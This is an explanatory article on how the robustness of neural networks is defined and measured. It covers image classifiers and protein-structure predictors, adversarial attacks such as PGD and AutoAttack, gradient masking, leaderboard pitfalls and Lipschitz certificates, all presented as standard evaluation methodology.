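# Measuring the robustness of neural networks in classification and protein structure prediction

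## What a robustness measure has to specify

A neural network's robustness is the degree to which its output stays the same when its input changes slightly. The subject developed around image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that networks that were accurate on ordinary photographs often misclassified them after changes to the pixels that a person could hardly see. Since 2021 researchers have also tested the robustness of networks that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, by replacing a few of a protein's amino acids.

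A robustness measure quantifies how much a model's output changes over a stated set of input changes. Defining one requires four choices: which input changes to allow, how to score a change in the output, how to combine the scores into one figure, and whether to compare the new output with the model's original output or with the truth. Official definitions leave most of these choices open. A draft standard on statistical robustness tests from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, defines stability as the ability to produce invariant output "under specified perturbations on input". This definition requires the new output to match the original one, but it leaves the other three choices to whoever runs the test, so one study can call a model robust and another can call it fragile without the two contradicting each other.

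### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score as the label.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and biologists write the chain as a string of letters called its sequence. The chain folds into a shape that much of the protein's function in the cell depends on. AlphaFold (from Google DeepMind), RoseTTAFold (from the University of Washington) and ESMFold (from Meta) predict this structure from the sequence. They give the position of each residue's atoms and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

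AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold also take in a multiple sequence alignment, or MSA. A search program looks through databases for relatives of the target protein, such as its counterparts in other species, and stacks their sequences in a table with matching positions in the same column. The table shows which mutations have survived evolution. A column that hardly varies marks a residue that the protein cannot easily do without. Two columns that vary together suggest that the two residues touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

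The MSA complicates robustness tests because a tester who changes five letters of the target changes only one row of a table that may have thousands. If the search finds the same relatives as before, the other rows still support the original structure. ESMFold works from the target sequence alone, using a language model that learned from millions of proteins to fill in hidden residues. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) contrasts it with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold.

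### Which input changes count

A robustness measure's perturbation set is the set of input changes it allows. For images this is usually a ball, which contains every image within a given distance (the radius) of the original. Two common definitions of distance are L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by 0.03 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.66, while shifting a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 under both definitions. The single-value change is therefore larger under L-infinity but smaller under L2, so a radius means little without the definition of distance it uses.

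Balls of this kind also leave out changes that matter in practice. Rotating a picture of a dog by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value, but the picture still shows the same dog. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen papers that estimate how often random changes alter a network's output, and only two of them cover changes such as rotation and translation. Estimating how often the output changes also requires a probability distribution over the perturbation set. Evenly spread noise and noise that clusters near the original image can fill the same ball but produce different failure rates.

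Each residue in a protein is one of a fixed set of amino acids, so it can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03. Some replacements disturb a protein far more than others, so *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2021) scores each replacement with a table called BLOSUM62 instead of simply counting the changed residues.

The table goes back to Henikoff and Henikoff (1992), in *Amino acid substitution matrices from protein blocks*. They took some 2,000 blocks, which are stretches of related proteins lined up without gaps, and counted how often each pair of amino acids shares a column. They divided each count by what chance alone would give, took the logarithm to base 2, doubled it and rounded. A score of 0 means that a pair turns up as often as chance predicts. Leucine and isoleucine score 2, which is about twice as often as chance; tryptophan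 and alanine score −3, about a third as often. (The 62 refers to a precaution. Before counting, Henikoff and Henikoff grouped sequences at least 62% identical and gave each group the weight of one, so that crowds of near-copies would not swamp the tally.)

If $B_{ab}$ is the score for amino acids $a$ and $b$, the BLOSUM distance from a sequence $S$ to a changed sequence $S'$ is

$$D(S,S') = \sum_i \left(B_{s_i s_i} - B_{s_i s'_i}\right).$$

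The penalty for replacing a residue is its score when paired with itself minus its score when paired with the new residue. Unchanged residues have no penalty. Leucine paired with itself scores 4, so changing leucine to isoleucine has a penalty of 4 − 2 = 2. The penalty is 5 − 2 = 3 for lysine to arginine and 6 − 2 = 4 for aspartate to glutamate. These are mild changes between chemically similar residues. Changing tryptophan to alanine has a penalty of 11 − (−3) = 14.

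The reverse change counts as smaller. Alanine paired with itself scores only 4, so changing alanine to tryptophan counts as 4 − (−3) = 7. The measure is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, which must be the same in both directions. As a result, a mutant can count as similar to the original when the original does not count as similar to the mutant. Jha and colleagues set a limit of 20. Changing two alanines to tryptophans gives a total of 14, which is within the limit, but changing them back gives 28, which exceeds it.

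The formula has two further limits that affect how to read results. First, it ignores where a residue sits. Replacing a tryptophan with alanine adds 14 to the sum whether the residue is in the packed interior of a protein, where the change may leave a hole, or on a loose end, where it may hardly matter. Second, it cannot score deletions, because it compares residues position by position. Feldman and colleagues, who do delete residues, report the share of the sequence they alter instead of using a BLOSUM budget.

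### How to score a change in the output

For a classifier, the simplest score is 0 if the predicted label is right and 1 if it is wrong. A finer score is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It typically grows as the network puts less confidence in the correct class, so it can show that a prediction is getting worse before the predicted label changes.

Structures need more care, because a structure that has merely turned in space is still the same structure. The usual remedy is to superimpose the two structures first and then measure the distance $d_i$ that remains between the two positions of each residue, normally those of its central carbon atom. The root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, of $n$ residues is

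$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

It comes in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre, and has no upper limit. Squaring gives the few worst residues most of the weight.

GDT-TS, the "total score" of the Global Distance Test, instead averages the fractions of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their counterparts. A residue 9 Å away therefore lowers the score as much as one 90 Å away. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses both RMSD and GDT-TS. Its printed formula for GDT-TS compares the squared distance with the four thresholds, which is probably a notation error. Taken literally, it would reduce the 8 Å threshold to 2.8 Å.

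The TM-score replaces the thresholds with a smooth curve:

$$\mathrm{TM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}.$$

The distance scale $d_0$ grows with the length of the protein, so that scores for large and small proteins are comparable. It is about 3.65 Å for 100 residues. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more usually means that the two structures have the same overall fold.

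The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares two structures without superimposing them. For each residue, it takes the distances to all neighbors within 15 Å in the reference structure. It then finds the share of these distances that the other structure preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares.

Two comparisons of a 100-residue protein illustrate how far these scores can disagree. In the first, 90 residues match exactly and the other ten, a flexible tail, are displaced by 30 Å. In the second, every residue is displaced by 3 Å, in scattered directions.

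| Score | Only the tail has moved | Every residue is 3 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| RMSD | 9.5 Å | 3 Å |
| GDT-TS | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| TM-score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| lDDT | close to 1, if the tail had few neighbours and moved as one piece | roughly 0.5 |

The loose tail is three times as bad when measured by RMSD, but it is the smaller change by every other score. Most biologists would agree with the other scores, since a floppy tail has no fixed position to get wrong. Feldman and colleagues therefore rely on the TM-score for the overall fold and treat RMSD as secondary. Alkhouri and colleagues acknowledge that RMSD is sensitive to outliers but still use it to select their mutated sequences, and a search for the largest RMSD may well find the proteins with loose ends.

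AlphaFold's confidence value, pLDDT, is the network's prediction, from 0 to 100, of the lDDT that the structure around each residue would score against the real protein. It resembles the measures in this family but isn't one of them, because it is computed without a second structure. A flexible tail typically receives low values, but these apply only to the tail's own residues, so they lower an average only in proportion to the tail's length.

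### Many changes, one number

A perturbation set can contain an astronomical number of changed inputs, and their scores have to end up as one figure. The worst case takes the largest score in the set. The average weights every change by its probability. Between them lies the quantile, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, recommend as a training target. They pick a small share $\rho$ and look for the lowest level $u$ that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

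$$u(\rho) = \min\{u : \Pr[\text{loss} > u] \le \rho\}.$$

Different measures can give very different values for the same network and image. Suppose the loss is 0 for 99% of the changes around an image and 10 for the remaining 1%. The worst-case loss is 10 and the average is 0.1. The quantile is 0 when $\rho$ is 5%, because it leaves out the worst 5% of changes, which include all those with a loss of 10. When $\rho$ is 0.5%, the quantile is 10. Conditional value-at-risk, which averages the loss over only the worst share of changes, is 2 for the worst 5%.

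Zhao distinguishes three forms of worst-case robustness. The first is whether the set contains any adversarial example, an input found by search on which the output is wrong or changes greatly. The second is the largest loss over the set. The third is the robustness radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a randomly drawn change to the input leaves the model's output the same, whereas Robey and colleagues use the probability that the output is correct.

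All this concerns a single input. Measuring a whole model's robustness also requires combining results across inputs, and the rule for this can differ from the rule for combining results across changes to one input. For example, robust accuracy, the most common measure for classifiers, is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a specified attack. It uses the worst change found for each input, then averages over inputs.

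The choice between testing for the worst allowed change and averaging over random changes can reverse a ranking of networks. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans, with random noise that varies between hospitals' equipment. One version withstands every allowed change on 80% of scans, but noise often fools it on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random changes overall, but on many more scans there is some allowed change that would fool it. If noise fools the first version half the time on its weaker 20%, it misreads 10% of scans, compared with 5% for the second. Robust accuracy, the share of scans on which a network withstands every allowed change, would still favour the first version. That preference makes sense when an attacker chooses the input, because a weak spot of any size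 is enough, but scanner noise is random.

### The model's first answer or the truth

For an input $x$, $h(x)$ is the model's answer, $c(x)$ is the correct answer, and $x'$ is the changed input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. An attack succeeds under "prediction change" if $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$, under "corrupted instance" if it differs from $c(x)$, and under "error region" if it differs from $c(x')$.

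A robustness measure that uses the model's own first answer as its reference can give a useless classifier a perfect score. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dogs" whatever the input. No change to the input, however large, alters its answer, so it is perfectly robust when judged by prediction change. Its accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly, is only the share of dogs in the test set, or 10% if the set has ten equally common classes.

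Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that the model is right on the next input it receives in use. NIST, the US standards agency, adopts an international definition under which reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". The always-"dog" classifier makes no errors at a dog show, although the network itself has not changed. Any reliability claim therefore depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a model receives in use.

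Comparing with $c(x)$ prevents the "dog" classifier from counting as robust, since every picture of a truck is now a failure. Wang and colleagues choose this definition partly for that reason. But it assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. Suppose a model has perfectly learned a rule that answers "yes" only if two switches are both on. If both are on and one is then turned off, the model's answer and the correct answer both change from "yes" to "no". The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a successful attack, even though the model is never wrong; only the error-region definition does not. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use, but it is hard to apply in practice because, as Wang and colleagues observe, testers rarely have correct answers for the changed inputs.

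The measures introduced so far fill the four places as follows.

| Measure | Allowed changes | Score | Combination | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Images within a stated distance | Label right or wrong | Worst found per image, then average | True label of the original |
| Wang and colleagues | Random noise around each image | Label right or wrong | Average per image, then average | True label of the original |
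| Robey and colleagues | Random noise around each image | Loss | Quantile per image, then average | True label of the original |
| Jha and colleagues | Sequences within 20 BLOSUM units | RMSD, inverted so that high means robust | Worst found per protein | Model's first prediction |
| Alkhouri and colleagues | The same, with at most five residues changed | RMSD and GDT-TS | Largest RMSD in a random sample | Model's first prediction |
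| Feldman and colleagues | A stated share of residues, altered so as to disrupt | Mainly TM-score | Averages, and the share of proteins that keep their fold | Model's first prediction |

### When the output ought to change

For images, the three definitions mostly agree. They identify the same failures if the model classifies the original image correctly and no allowed change alters the image's true class. Measurements on real image datasets, cited by Zhao and colleagues, support the second condition. Images of different classes lay at least $2r$ apart, with $r$ about three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use. A small pixel change should therefore leave the true label unchanged, and a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

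The protein studies use the same reasoning. Jha and colleagues point out that natural proteins sharing half their residues typically have structures within about 1 Å RMSD of each other, and those sharing 40% within about 2.5 Å. They infer that a few mild replacements should barely change a predictor's output, and they treat the exceptions, in which a small change alters the whole fold, as rare. This seems fair as a rule of thumb for mild changes, but the figures come from natural proteins, and evolution had already removed the variants that failed to fold. A mutation designed by a tester has not gone through that selection, so it may leave the structure as it was, destroy it, or, in the few proteins known to switch folds, produce a different one.

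A prediction that stays the same after mutation can count for a predictor or against it. Jha and colleagues record robustness when the predicted structure survives five mild replacements. Feldman and colleagues replace up to 70% of the residues with deliberately unsuitable ones and treat an unchanged prediction as a sign of a problem, which they call structural invariance. They describe their test as "a question of invariance rather than accuracy" because, like Jha and colleagues, they compare each prediction with the model's own original one. Neither group has laboratory structures for its mutants. Both studies judge the model by a prior judgement about how the real protein would respond to the mutations.

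## Searching for the worst input: attack tests on image classifiers

Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change to each image, but there are too many allowed changes to try them all. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, and lets each of an image's 3,072 pixel values change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is an L-infinity radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each value has up to 17 options, so each image has up to about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. Testers therefore use an attack, a program that searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example.

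### Climbing the loss

Most attacks try to raise the loss, which can guide the search before the predicted label changes. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the problem is

$$\max_{x'\,:\,\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y),$$

where $f(x')$ is the list of class scores, $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$.

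The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use goes uphill despite its name. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only each number's sign, so every value moves up or down by the full step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range.

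Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, which the attack may change to anything from 92 to 108 in steps of 2. The search starts at a random point in that range, say 105. While the gradient is positive, the value rises to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 106. A pixel that began at 252 also cannot go above 255, the maximum pixel value.

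The attack changes all 3,072 pixel values at once, so their small effects add up. If each value raises the loss at a rate of 0.01 (with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1), moving all of them by 0.031 adds about 0.96 to the loss. This cuts the probability of the true class to about 38% of its original value.

The search can also stop at a local maximum of the loss, so testers repeat it from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any start causes a misclassification. Durgule used three starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, on small networks that classify greyscale images of clothing. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which Durgule took as a sign that 20 steps were enough. This is weak evidence because the loss also levels off at a local maximum. Loss curves are also a poor guide to robustness, since Durgule's looked alike for networks with substantially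 different robust accuracies.

### Why the result can only be too high

When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can feed it to the network and confirm the error. When it finds nothing, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Let $R$ be the share of test images for which no allowed change causes an error, and $R_A$ the share that survives attack $A$. The survivors include every image that is really safe, plus those whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so

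$$R_A \ge R.$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are safe from any attack. An attack that succeeds on only 300 of the other 500 gives a robust accuracy of 70%, when the true figure is 50%. Careless testing can therefore overstate robust accuracy but not understate it.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing $R$ exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds on $R$. Certified accuracy, which rests on proof, is a lower bound. If an image counts as broken when either of two attacks breaks it, adding the second attack can lower the upper bound or leave it unchanged.

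### Gradient masking

PGD can fail because of gradient masking, in which the gradient vanishes or points in an unhelpful direction even though adversarial examples lie nearby. One simple way to cause this is to multiply all of a network's class scores by 1,000. The order of the scores stays the same, so every input keeps its label and $R$ does not change. But the probabilities become so extreme that the computer rounds them to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. PGD uses the gradient's sign, so it could still follow a tiny gradient, but a gradient of zero gives it no direction. It therefore stays where it started, and the test counts nearly every correctly classified image as robust.

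Something similar happened by accident to classifiers that read marks on paper ballots. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), two kinds of trained network gave their answers with complete confidence, and the gradients used to attack them were zero. The study traced this to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic and fixed it by using a different loss. Other networks mask gradients by design, for example by rounding the input to a few levels, so that a small change to a pixel usually has no effect and a slightly larger one has a sudden effect.

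Testers can sometimes tell when an attack has missed adversarial examples. A larger ball contains every image in a smaller one, so $R$ cannot rise with the radius. If measured accuracy rises, the search has failed somewhere, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such a rise on a third kind of network. Another check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds on images where PGD fails, the gradients were misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to a range of models and found masking in one type. On the others, the gradient-free attack did worse than PGD. The study takes this as confirmation that there was no masking, but both attacks may have missed the same adversarial examples.

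### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

By 2020 researchers had published many defences whose robust accuracy fell sharply under better attacks. That year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD). One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score by another gap between scores, so multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The Square attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

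Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri's (2026) review of the field in *AUTO-ART*, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

The four attacks can give very different results on the same network, so using only one can greatly overstate the network's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face-recognition network with a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data. Of 1,024 images, 88.8% survived Square, 0.9% survived each version of APGD, and none survived all four attacks.

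Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack, with a fixed perturbation radius for each dataset. They admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that networks that break these rules mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they look unreliable, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved on each model. The difference was tiny for the leader in 2021, which still classified 66.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 66.56% when another attack was added.

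In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a radius of 8/255, none newer than 2024. The most robust model classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack, while the average model scored 53.4% under AutoAttack and 87.5% without an attack. The most robust model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) that filters out small deviations of a trained network's internal signals from their averages.

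Two papers from 2026 report slightly higher figures outside the leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network with random components, which the leaderboard's entry rules exclude. AutoAttack has a version for such networks that averages gradients over random draws (20 here), but Croce and colleagues warn that averaging may not be enough. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for a network whose design masks gradients, using a test Wang devised for it. These two figures and the leaderboard's come from three different tests, so a lead of about one point means little.

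### The price in ordinary accuracy

Most robust models get their robustness from adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the right answer on the altered images. This tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Papers on robust models usually report the models' accuracy without an ordinary model's for comparison, so Bunzel set out to provide that comparison for 186 models on four of the leaderboard's lists.

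The study trained no new models. It took each robust model's accuracy on unaltered images from the leaderboard and subtracted the published accuracy of ordinary models. It compared each robust model with the best ordinary model on record and with an ordinary model of the same architecture. For 94 of the 184 models that had a match, no figure was published for the same architecture, so Bunzel used a closely related architecture.

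| Dataset and allowed change | Robust models | Their mean accuracy, no attack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 points | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

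The last column is the better estimate of how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. The stand-in architectures do not seem to explain the gap in the first row, since the gap is 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact match. However, the published accuracies come from different training recipes. Isolating the effect would require training each network with and without robust training, which Bunzel lists as future work.

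Someone choosing a model may care more about how it compares with the best ordinary one. The leaderboard's top model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on average, half the gap for the whole list. Better architectures and training have raised accuracy on unaltered and attacked images together, so the gap is not fixed.

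### Robust to which change?

A network trained against one kind of change can be weak against another. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, all trained for L-infinity, with other kinds of change as well. Averaged over the kinds of change, robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than for L-infinity alone. Under whichever kind was worst for the model, it was 23.5 points lower. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but the results put that gap at 11.2.)

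The most damaging attacks were usually L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes to the pixel values. Under the study's largest L1 budget, 10, an attacker can switch ten values from 0 to 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 rules out all of those switches, but it allows a faint change to all 3,072 values that adds up to an L1 distance of 96. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so training against one kind of attack may not help against the other. The 23.5-point drop also depends on the budgets, and would have been smaller with a smaller L1 budget. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than its direction. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, with 16 models and nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

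Talluri also tried to predict AutoAttack's ranking without running any attacks. The proxy uses the network's internal features for 500 images. It takes the mean distance between class centres, subtracts the mean distance of images from their own class centre, and divides the result by the distance between centres. A high value means tight, well-separated classes. The calculation involves no altered inputs, so the proxy is only an indirect estimate of robustness.

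Its ranking agreed with AutoAttack's at a Kendall coefficient of 0.82. This coefficient is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 0.82 corresponds to about four reversed pairs. In the scores that Talluri prints for each model, only three pairs are reversed, which would give 0.87.

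Either value looks good, but ten models are very few, and two of them were easy to rank because they came last on both measures. For the other eight, whose robust accuracies lie between 63% and 71%, the value calculated from the printed scores is 0.79. Talluri also set the proxy's thresholds on the same ten models. The proxy does save time, at about 12 seconds per model on a graphics processor. It could help decide which models to attack first, but these results do not establish that it can replace the attack, least of all for a new design.

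### Who chooses the input

Worst-case testing suits systems that face an attacker, because an attacker needs only one weak spot and can keep searching until they find it. If $R$ were known, it would hold against every attacker who stays inside the perturbation set, regardless of their knowledge or resources.

AutoAttack assumes an attacker with a complete copy of the network. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this unrealistic for most deployed systems, whose owners keep the parameters secret and can limit the number of queries. A more likely attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine such attacks against 181 models. The attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both robust or both ordinary.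 Earlier studies had used only ordinary substitutes and therefore, according to Fenaux and colleagues, underestimated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

A low robust accuracy under AutoAttack may overstate the danger to a system whose parameters are secret, but tests with a weak attacker who lacks access to them can understate it. Secret parameters can also leak. If a model's parameters are public, it is realistic to assume that the attacker has a complete copy.

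### Attacks built for one defence

Testing every defence with a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, makes results comparable. But designers can then tune a defence, knowingly or not, until those attacks fail, without making the network any more robust. RobustBench acknowledges this risk on its site and invites adaptive attacks, which a tester writes for one particular defence after studying how it works.

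The clearest recent example is defences with dummy classes. These give a ten-class network twenty outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. The network is trained to assign adversarial examples of a dog to "dummy dog", and in use the system converts "dummy dog" back to "dog". AutoAttack pushes the score for "dog" below some other score, and the easiest one to raise is "dummy dog", which still produces the right answer. The attack fails because it optimises for the wrong goal, even though the gradients work well.

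*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attack whose loss lowers the real and dummy scores together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA, which took 1,000 steps to AutoAttack's 4,900. By its third step, DAWA had already reduced accuracy below AutoAttack's final result. On two other networks of the same type, accuracy was 57.18% and 50.18% under AutoAttack, and 31.32% and 39.83% respectively under DAWA. The leaderboard's three entry rules allow such a defence because it has gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop.

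An error of this size can reverse a ranking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network with the same basic architecture (ResNet-18), dataset and radius. The dummy-class network is 8 points ahead of this network under AutoAttack, but 21 points behind when each is measured by the best known attack on it.

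Purification defences, which clean the image with a generative model before classifying it, have a similar weakness. Talluri reports that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu showed in 2025 that the robustness of these defences collapses when the attacker correctly computes the gradients through the cleaning step and samples its random outputs enough times.

AutoAttack has been much more reliable on conventional adversarially trained networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derived an attack from a different formulation of the problem, ran it on the leaderboard's top models and got almost the same robust accuracies. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, FAB and Square found no adversarial examples that the two APGD attacks had missed. When several differently built attacks give about the same robust accuracy, the bound is probably close to $R$. The complaint about tuning therefore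 applies mainly to defences with unusual mechanisms. A high AutoAttack score for one of those is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked the mechanism itself.

Designers often write the attacks on their own defenses, and they would prefer those attacks to fail. Amini and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack for *MeanSparse* that looks for changes that get around the filter. On a small network, robust accuracy was 51.56% without the filter and, under the worst attack they tried, 53.56% or 55.26% with it, depending on the filter's strength. The filter still helped, but this network was much smaller than the one that leads the leaderboard. Wang went further and attacked two smoother stand-ins for the masked network, then tried the resulting images on the real one and added the Square attack. This design is sensible, but an outsider's attack would still provide stronger evidence.

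Outsiders rarely try to break a defence because each attempt takes expert time, but automation may change that. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri cites, Carlini and colleagues had AI agents try to break published defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but on only 13% of the defences in their original form, while another model broke 21% of the originals. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

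### What a failed search leaves open

Even when two attacks are strong and well matched, each can miss many images that the other breaks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, and compares it with an established attack of the same kind. Each had 10,000 iterations or queries per image. Across 13 CIFAR-10 test settings, the new attack broke 455 images that the older one missed, and the older one broke 263 that the new one missed. A tester who used only the new attack, the stronger of the two, would have counted those 263 images as robust.

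Running both attacks removes these errors but not the ones that neither attack can find, and nobody knows how many of those remain. An image that survives an attack may therefore still have an adversarial example within the radius. The result doesn't give a probability that it has none, because the search is not a random sample of the ball. It also doesn't show how the network behaves just outside the radius or under a different kind of change. It shows only that a particular program with a particular budget found no adversarial example, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the program suits the network. Ruling out an adversarial example requires an argument that covers every image in the perturbation set at once.

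## Proving a bound: certificates and estimated limits

Arguments about a whole perturbation set usually use the robustness radius, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. An adversarial example at distance 0.8 shows that the radius is at most 0.8, while a proof that every input within 0.3 has the same label as the original shows that the radius is at least 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a distance proved this way a certificate.

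A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that the label is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a truck for a dog may have a large certificate for the wrong label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the radius of a misclassified input to zero. Certified accuracy likewise counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and has a certificate at least as large as the stated radius.

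### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and chooses the class by its sign. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the distance to it is

$$r = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the margin, the amount the score must change before the label changes. The denominator is $\|w\|_2$, the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. The score changes fastest along $w$, by $\|w\|_2$ per unit of distance. The formula gives the exact radius, so measuring a linear classifier's robustness doesn't require an attack.

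For L-infinity changes, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 1 and each of the 3,072 weights is 0.01. The L2 radius is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and the L-infinity radius is 1/30.72, or about 8.3/255. The L-infinity radius is slightly larger than the 8/255 used in the usual test, so the prediction for this image would not change under that test.

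### The Lipschitz constant

The slope of a neural network's scores varies from place to place, so no single weight norm can serve as the divisor. The Lipschitz constant $L$ takes over that role. It is the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input moves:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

For a classifier with several classes, the margin $m(x)$ is the highest score minus the second highest. If $L$ bounds the whole list of scores in L2 distance, the label cannot change within

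$$C(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the top score can fall while its rival rises. If the list of scores changes by a length $d$, the two scores can each move $d/\sqrt{2}$ toward each other, which closes the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,d$. With scores of 5 and 3 and $L = 1$, the certificate is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Multiplying all scores by 1,000, which stops PGD, also multiplies both the margin and $L$ by 1,000, so the certificate does not change.

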